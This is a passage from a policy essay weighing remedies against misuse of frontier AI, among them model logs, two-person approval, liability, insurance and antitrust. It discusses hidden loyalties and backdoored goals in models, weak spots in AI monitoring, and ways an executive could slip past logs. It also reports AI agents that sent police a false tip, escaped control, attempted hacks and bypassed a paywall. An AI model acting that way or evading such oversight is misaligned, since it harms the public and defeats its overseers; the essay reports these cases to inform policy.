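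Inspectors would also have to check that the company was selling the same version of a model that it used itself. Otherwise, it could meet the duty on paper by selling a version that lacks the abilities it values most. Fable 5's restrictions on frontier AI research, for example, apply to customers but not to Anthropic's own researchers.

### Models that obey the law

Cotra also wants companies to train their models to obey the law rather than the company. Internal controls would make it difficult for anyone, including the chief executive, to secretly train the models to do otherwise. A model trained this way could refuse an illegal order, as the Soviet soldiers did. It would be especially valuable in a company where AI had replaced most of the employees who might have objected.

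A model that refuses illegal requests would not stop legal misuse, and it can't check the facts it receives. Companies often hire outsiders to test their security by trying to break into their computers, so an executive could falsely tell the model that a hacking target had agreed to such a test. The executive could also use a "helpful only" copy without safeguards, so inspectors would need to know where every such copy was and who could use it.

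Finding a secret loyalty is harder than testing whether a model refuses to help with crimes, since the model may behave perfectly until a particular moment. Some evidence is encouraging, though. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded. The fourth failed, and it could only send the model prompts, without seeing its parameters or training data.

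This suggests that inspectors have a fair chance with deep access and very little chance without it. But the teams knew they were looking for a problem, and nobody was trying to obstruct them. A chief executive who had planted a loyalty in a model could delete the training records, so inspectors should receive those records during training instead of asking for them afterwards.

### Logs and limits on executives

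A log of internal use would record who gave a model an order, what the order was and what the model did. Charnock and colleagues include such logging and a list of prohibited uses among the safeguards that a company should disclose. If a senior executive's own staff control the system that holds the log, the executive may be able to have it altered. An outside body should therefore hold a copy that the company can add to but not change.

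Somebody also has to read the log, and no human team could read everything that thousands of AI agents do, so companies use other models to pick out suspicious activity. However, Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein, a METR researcher, found several new vulnerabilities in part of Anthropic's internal monitoring after attacking it for three weeks. Anthropic also admitted in the Mythos Preview system card that, late in testing, it had found mistakes that could have led it to overestimate how reliably it could monitor models' reasoning. And a monitoring model that was secretly loyal to the executive might ignore the orders it should flag.

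Limits on what one person can do alone are simpler. Banks often require two employees to approve a large transfer. A developer could require a second person, from a department the first does not control, to approve any use of a model without safeguards or any task aimed at another organisation's computers. Inspectors could test the rule by trying to break it. The rule would fail if both people supported the misuse, or if the second person depended on the first for their job. A chief executive's requests should therefore go to someone whom only the board can dismiss.

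### Whistleblowers

Employees may notice misuse that no inspector thought to look for. California's frontier AI law protects employees who work on critical safety risks. It also requires the company to investigate their anonymous reports and send them monthly updates. In January 2026, Kwon and Casper found no comparable protection in New York's law.

An ordinary engineer who saw a model breaking into a competitor's computers would probably have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which covers reporting a crime to the authorities or refusing to take part. A federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 would go further by protecting employees and contractors who report any violation of federal law related to AI. This broader protection is worth having because an employee who discovers something strange shouldn't need a lawyer to work out which statute applies.

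Whistleblowing may not be enough. An AI researcher can own company shares worth millions of dollars, which would lose value if the company's crimes came out. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects in large cases. Under the same scheme, California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation would pay a whistleblower at most $300,000 per violation. Whistleblowing also depends on people knowing what the company is doing, and fewer people will know as AI agents take over more of the work.

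### Equal treatment for customers

Victims can see some abuse happening but can't check the reasons for it. *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan 2026), a proposal from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, uses Anthropic's decision to cut off Windsurf as its main example. The proposal would forbid a developer from discriminating unreasonably among "similarly situated" customers in price, speed, reliability or access to new versions. The developer's own products would count as customers. The developer could not favour companies it had invested in when computing power was short, or use a customer's confidential business information to compete with that customer.

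Ramzanali and Rajan point out that OpenAI's investment fund owns part of Harvey, a legal software company that uses OpenAI's models. OpenAI therefore has a financial reason to treat Harvey better than Harvey's competitors. They don't accuse OpenAI of doing so. In the invented case of the law-software firm that waits five months for access to a new model, their rule would let the firm ask why the developer's own legal product already runs on the model if it is too dangerous for the firm's product.

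Customers could detect some violations by measuring speed and outages, and developers would have to publish their prices and their policies on refusing service. The sample law leaves open who would enforce it. It also contains exceptions for security, illegal activity and foreign adversaries, which a developer could interpret too broadly. Ramzanali and Rajan say Anthropic could not have cut off Windsurf under their rule. They are probably right, though Anthropic might have argued that a firm about to join OpenAI was not in the same situation as its other customers.

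The rule applies to models that a company offers to others, so it would not cover one kept in-house. But it would make a duty to sell harder to evade, because a developer could not charge a rival $1 million an answer for its best model. Europe is unlikely to adopt a similar rule soon. *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026) reports that the European Commission decided not to extend its main law on digital gatekeepers to generative AI.

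### An order to search a rival's systems

Suppose an executive at an AI developer fears that a competitor is about to launch a better model. On a Friday evening, the executive orders an unreleased model to break into the competitor's file storage and copy its test results. The model finishes by Sunday, after 200 tasks. This is already a crime, so the value of the remedies depends mainly on whether they stop the executive beforehand or make getting caught likely.

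| Remedy | Would it prevent the break-in? | Would it reveal the break-in? |
|---|---|---|
| Check at release | No | No |
| Quarterly assessment | No | Only if the assessors also examine how staff use the model |
| Duty to sell | Perhaps, if the competitor had bought the model and fixed the flaw | No |
| Training to obey the law | Yes, unless the executive disguises the order or uses an unguarded copy | Perhaps, if someone sees that the model refused |
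| Approval by a second person | Yes, unless that person agrees or the executive gets around the rule | Perhaps, if that person reports the request |
| Log held outside the company | No, though it may deter the executive | Yes, if the log is complete and someone recognises the attack |
| Whistleblower protection | No | Only if an employee finds out |
| Equal treatment of customers | No | No |

A second person's approval looks like the best way to prevent the crime, because it doesn't depend on the model's judgement. The outside log is the best way to discover it afterwards. If reviewers read a random 1% of tasks and always recognised an attack, they would have about an 87% chance (1 − 0.99^200) of seeing at least one of the 200. If they recognised only one in ten, because each step looked like ordinary security work, the chance would fall to about 18%. Monitoring specifically for contact with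 other organisations' computers should work much better than random checks.

The executive could still avoid the log by running a copy of the model on separate machines. Charnock and colleagues propose that companies report how much of their computing goes to internal models, and an inspector could compare that figure with the log. If a copy ran for months, the inspector might notice a gap between the two, but 200 tasks over one weekend would use far too little computing to notice.

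## Is there a better answer than a government power to block releases?

A power to block releases could protect the leading companies from the competitors that keep them in check. It would also do little to control models built abroad or already free to download. Critics who make these objections often prefer other remedies, such as making developers pay for the harm they cause.

### Would the rule protect the biggest companies?

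Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), an essay by the technology adviser Eric Miller, makes the most direct case, arguing that only rich companies such as Anthropic could afford independent testing and that a ten-person start-up could not cope with complex compliance rules. Miller compares the result to letting the makers of brand-name drugs design the approval process for generic ones. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, has made a similar charge about scrutiny of open-weight models, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). The libertarian magazine Reason's *This AI Company Wants Washington To Keep Its Competitors Off the Market* raised the same worry about Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. A year later, Reason's *The age of stupid—and self-serving—AI regulation is here!* (2026) cited Mark Zuckerberg's 2018 admission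 that new rules would be easier for Facebook to follow than for a small company.

Some people who support regulation share this worry. Stoller (2026), in *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*, wants much tougher action against monopolies, but thinks the more immediate danger is letting the people who build AI decide how they are governed. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, argues that the companies don't need to capture a regulator if they create the regulations themselves.

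Miller gives no cost figures, but if a thorough evaluation cost, say, $10 million, it would add 1% to the cost of a model that took $1 billion to train. It would roughly triple the cost of DeepSeek's V3, which the company said it trained for just over $5 million. Goldstein and Salib (2026) doubt that AI is a natural monopoly mainly because of cheap followers like V3, so a flat testing cost would fall hardest on the developers that do most to keep the market open.

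The usual reply is to exempt smaller developers. Amodei has defended such rules by saying they would apply only above a certain level of training spending, or only to cutting-edge models (Fortune, 2026). V3 took roughly 3 × 10^24 operations to train, about a thirtieth of the threshold in the state laws. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would require a licensed evaluator's judgement only for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue, which would exempt Miller's ten-person start-up.

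Thresholds are less help to a company that is about to catch up with the leader, because such a company becomes a useful check on the leader at about the time it grows large enough for the rules to apply. If the regulator approved the leader's model in one month but took three months to approve the challenger's, the leader would have the market to itself for two extra months. At METR's rate, the length of task that the best models can complete grows by nearly half in two months.

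*Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), Erick Erickson's column in The Alpena News, gives a good example of what can go wrong. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which used to regulate American airlines, never approved a new major carrier in 40 years. The board could refuse an airline on economic grounds, for instance because existing carriers already served a route well enough. Congress began removing those controls in 1978, while the Federal Aviation Administration kept certifying airlines as safe, and many new airlines entered the market. The lesson for AI is that danger should be the only legal ground for refusing a release, and that every developer should get the same deadline.

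Critics also question the companies' motives, but this argument is weaker. The economist Alex Tabarrok argues that the standard model of regulatory capture does not fit the AI companies. Cowen, who shares a blog with him, agrees, and thinks the chief executives mainly want to win the race rather than control the regulator. He points out that investment in computing power is increasing despite the talk of a pause. A company that expected regulators to keep its rivals out would have less reason to spend so much on beating them.

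*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) adds that Amodei was discussing the risk of superintelligence in 2013, before Anthropic or OpenAI existed. It also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which more than half put the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power at 10% or higher. The leading companies also want different rules. In Massachusetts, Anthropic endorsed a bill that required independent testing every six months and let the attorney general sue, while OpenAI endorsed a version without those provisions.

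This is persuasive about motives, but a rule can entrench a company even if its leaders support the rule sincerely. Who writes the rule and what it says matter more. Capture can also produce a rule that is too weak. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, found that the most common stories used to justify industry influence were that regulation stifles innovation, creates red tape or harms the national interest. Anthropic's leaked draft bill fits the pattern of a rule that is too weak better than it fits Miller's account. Its self-certified evaluators would be unlikely to keep a start-up out of the market, but they also might not stop Anthropic from releasing a dangerous model.

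### Models beyond Washington's reach

In July 2026 a Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3, came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration considered measures against open models, including sanctions on Chinese developers accused of distillation, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

On 24 July, 32 companies and industry groups, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a letter against restrictions on open-weight models. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) reports that it had 235 signatories by 2 August. According to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026), the signatories argued that open models increase competition and free customers from dependence on one provider,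 and that defenders need models comparable to the ones attackers use. They also argued that a few closed models would be single points of failure, and that outsiders might not notice when they went wrong. The signatories admitted that a developer loses control of a model once it publishes the weights, and that modified versions are hard to trace.

OpenAI and Google signed too. Anthropic was the only frontier developer to decline, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). In a statement on open-weight models, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never advocated banning them and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He saw little security benefit in banning American businesses from using Chinese models, because legitimate businesses are unlikely to be the ones using them for crime. He wanted tighter controls on chip sales to China, action against large-scale distillation,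 and mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

Amodei rejected the letter's assumption that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He feared that a model might help someone make a pandemic virus quickly, while a defence against it would take years. In *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, Masnick (2026) was not persuaded by the distinction between restricting open models and banning them, and warned that restrictions would leave the rest of the world building on Chinese technology. Most people in this argument have a commercial interest in it. Nvidia makes the chips that run open models and Microsoft rents out computers to run them on, while Anthropic has never released an open-weight model.

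Amodei concedes the critics' main point, that testing would have to be global to be effective, so even the Chinese Communist Party would have to take part. An American agency can block sales of a foreign model in the United States, but it cannot stop someone abroad from publishing one. Strict rules at home could also reduce the supply of American open models without reducing the danger much.

This is a strong objection to relying on an American law to keep dangerous abilities from criminals, but a much weaker one to using such a law to restrain American developers. If Anthropic or OpenAI runs a model recklessly, American courts can reach the company, its staff and most of its customers' payments, regardless of what a laboratory in Beijing has published.

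For open models made in the United States, the objection even supports checking them early. A regulator can order Anthropic to switch off a closed model after release, as the Commerce Department showed in June, but it can act usefully on an open model only before publication.

### Making developers pay for harm

The economist Steven Shavell compared liability with regulation in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Liability works better when companies know more than officials about the risks they run. It works less well when companies might be unable to pay for the harm, or when nobody would trace the harm to them. All three conditions can apply to AI companies.

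Under negligence, the ordinary rule for accidents, a victim has to prove that a company failed to take reasonable care. Strict liability makes the company pay for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction*, gives the example of tiger owners, who in many places are responsible for anyone their tiger hurts, whatever precautions they took.

In an invented case, a developer can spend $20 million on tests that would cut the chance of a $1 billion accident from 5% to 2%. The tests are worth doing, because they prevent $30 million of expected harm. Whether a company that cares only about money will do them depends on the rule:

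| Rule | Expected cost without the tests | Expected cost with the tests | Does it test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence, with carelessness always proved | $50 million | $20 million | Yes |
| Negligence, with carelessness proved 30% of the time | $15 million | $20 million | No |
| Strict liability | $50 million | $40 million | Yes |
| Strict liability, but the company can pay only $500 million | $25 million | $30 million | No |

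The main attraction of strict liability is that courts don't have to decide whether the developer was careless. Negligence would work as well if courts could always recognise carelessness, but a judge may have no idea which tests a careful AI developer would have run, and the company holds the evidence.

In the last row it fails, because a company cannot lose more than it has. The company therefore treats any accident above that amount as if it did only that much damage. Economists call such a company "judgment-proof". The figures would be the same if the company could pay in full but victims could prove its role only half the time. Difficulty of proof is a serious problem for secret misuse, since a developer that breaks into a drug maker's server expects nobody to trace the attack.

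Trout does not count inability to pay among the main distortions in the frontier AI industry. The leading companies, at least, could clearly pay for a $1 billion accident. Anthropic earned that much in under six days in the third quarter of 2026. They might even be able to pay tens of billions. BP paid about $65 billion over the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010 and survived, partly by selling oil fields and other assets.

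A $500 billion disaster, by contrast, would amount to more than seven years of Anthropic's revenue at the third-quarter rate. The company is valued at nearly three times that amount, but its value depends on expected future profits, and its shares would probably collapse just when it needed to sell some. The suppliers it has promised hundreds of billions of dollars for computing power would also be claiming money. A start-up could run out of money after a much smaller accident, and an American victim would struggle to collect anything from a Chinese developer. If an accident killed millions of people, there might be no sensible sum to award.

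The law professor Zephyr Teachout thinks liability can prevent disasters, because investors will not finance a product that might ruin them. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), she argues that lawsuits made cars safer and forced drug companies to disclose risks that regulators had missed. She would strengthen existing law and let state attorneys general and private citizens enforce it, so that companies could not escape enforcement by capturing one federal agency.

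Her point about decentralised enforcement is a good one, but later events count against the claim about investors. In September an Anthropic researcher resigned publicly, saying the company was gambling with people's lives, and a colleague who remained there estimated the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at about 10%. Two months later investors valued the company at roughly $1.4 trillion. They may think the danger is exaggerated, or they may disregard it because nobody would be alive to sue.

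Liability also does not address near misses. In October, Anthropic disclosed that, months earlier, one of its agents had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Kahn reports that the police system flagged the tip as spam and nobody investigated it. When there is no harm, a company has almost nothing to pay, but the incident was a useful warning that Anthropic had lost track of what its agent was doing, and a regulator could act on that warning.

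Kahn mentions other drawbacks of strict liability. It could discourage open-source AI, presumably because a developer would have to pay for harm caused by people it cannot supervise. It could also push AI companies into their customers' businesses. A developer that must pay when a law firm's software goes wrong might prefer to sell the legal software itself, which would worsen the conflict of interest in the earlier example of the delayed model.

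Strict liability could achieve much of what a power to block releases would, with less risk of political abuse, when victims can trace the harm to a company and the company can pay the damages. For larger harms, liability can only supplement that power.

### The lawsuit to stop frontier development

Four nonprofits are trying to use existing law before a catastrophe happens. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*).

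Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) asks for a court order rather than damages. It cites the summer's escape of OpenAI's agents and says that companies later investigated thousands of similar events. One was an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library. In another, an Anthropic model got past a paywall to reach Georgia's vote counts. The complaint relies on California's ban on unlawful or unfair business practices and lists five practices it calls unlawful, including developing superintelligence and having AI systems repeatedly improve themselves (Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026)).

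The groups have a hard case to win. No statute forbids building superintelligence, so they must show that laws written for other purposes already forbid it. Private plaintiffs under this California law must also have lost money or property. The state's supreme court made this requirement easier for advocacy groups to meet in 2023, when it ruled that an organisation can qualify by diverting its own resources to fight a threat. Even a sympathetic judge might hesitate to take charge of an entire industry, and might leave the matter to Congress.

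The suit could still be valuable if it gets far enough for the plaintiffs to demand internal documents. But as a way to stop a dangerous model, it would leave the power to block with a single judge who has no technical staff, no published threshold for danger and no way to test a model. Anthropic's draft bill would prevent state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, which would probably end suits like this one. That would be easier to defend if the bill replaced them with a strong federal power.

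### When insurers act as regulators

If developers had to insure themselves against catastrophes, their insurers would have a financial reason to inspect them. An insurer can charge a careless company more, make it bear part of each loss, require particular safeguards or refuse to cover it. Some insurers have also paid for safety research and lobbied for stricter laws.

Insurance can also make a company less careful, because it knows someone else will pay. Economists call this moral hazard. Trout judges insurance by whether the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh this loss of caution. His evidence is mixed. Some insurers have enforced private safety codes, while others have underpriced their policies to win customers, or encouraged customers to tick boxes and hide information.

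Trout expects insurance to help most with catastrophes that hurt outsiders, where customers apply little pressure and executives tend to be overconfident. For frontier AI, he recommends a legal duty to insure against catastrophic risks only, preferably through a single specialised insurer. Ideally this would be a mutual, which belongs to the companies it insures. He would not let a developer meet the duty through an insurer it owned alone, because the company would still bear the risk.

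There is a good reason to have a single insurer, even when the aim is to limit concentrated power. Competing insurers might win business by asking fewer questions, as Chile's car inspectors did. In a mutual, OpenAI would share the cost of an accident at Anthropic, so each company would have a reason to look closely at the other's precautions. But each company would also learn something about its rival's business, and a mutual run by the leading companies could treat a newcomer harshly. That could entrench the leaders, so somebody would have to supervise the insurer.

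The size of the harm limits insurance too. American nuclear operators jointly provide roughly $16 billion of cover for an accident, and the law leaves Congress to decide what to do about damage beyond that. An AI insurer whose liability stopped at $16 billion would lose the same amount in a $20 billion disaster as in a $500 billion one. It would have good reason to make either less likely, but no financial reason to prefer the smaller one. It would also have little experience on which to base its prices.

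Insurance would mostly restrain recklessness, because policies generally exclude harm that the customer causes on purpose. An executive who ordered a cyberattack could not have the insurer pay for the damage. And if a developer needed insurance before it could release a model, an insurer that refused would in effect be blocking the release. It would be acting as a private regulator that, unlike a public one, did not have to answer to voters.

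### Antitrust and public support for rivals

Antitrust remedies address a developer's market power rather than any particular model. A court could make a dominant developer supply its rivals or sell part of its business. It could even split the company in two and give both halves the best model, which would quickly create a comparable rival because copying a model's parameters costs almost nothing. But in the Chilean inspection market, misconduct rose most when a monopolist got its first competitor, so a court would want safety rules in place before such a split.

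Recent cases give little reason to expect such bold orders. After the US government won its search case against Google, ProMarket, a publication on competition policy, ran criticism that the judge's cautious remedy was unlikely to open internet search to competition. Platformer's *Google gets away with it* reported that the company's third antitrust defeat had also led to very little. Even a bold order would probably take years to arrive.

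Antitrust law may also hinder safety agreements. Teachout says AI companies have asked for immunity from the ban on collusion, and argues that they can share safety information without that immunity. A joint promise to delay new models is a harder case, because it looks much like an agreement to limit supply. A narrow exemption, with a regulator approving each agreement, would be safer than a general one.

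Governments can also pay for competition. The public computing centres Kevin Frazier proposes would help universities and small companies, and a public grant does not give anyone the power to stop a release. But public funding is small compared with the industry's spending. In 2025 the European Union announced €20 billion for large AI computing centres, while Anthropic alone has since committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing. Public money is therefore more likely to produce good developers that trail the leaders than to produce another leader. Those developers would still help customers who want to leave a leading company, and would give defenders a model of their own. However, some of the money would speed up the race, and a government that pays for a developer's computers may expect favours in return.

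None of these remedies would stop a developer from releasing a model next week that could cause more damage than the company could pay for. They are more useful for problems that a power to block releases handles badly, such as moderate harm, unfair treatment of customers, and carelessness that continues after a model has passed its tests.

| Remedy | Before or after the harm | Replacement for a power to block, or supplement? |
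|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Payment comes after; the threat can deter beforehand | Could replace it for harms that are affordable and traceable; otherwise a supplement |
| The nonprofits' lawsuit | Before, if a judge agrees | An improvised version of the same power |
| Compulsory insurance | Conditions before, payment after | Supplement, unless a release requires cover |
| Antitrust remedies | Usually years after | Supplement |
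| Public support for rivals | Before, but slowly | Supplement |
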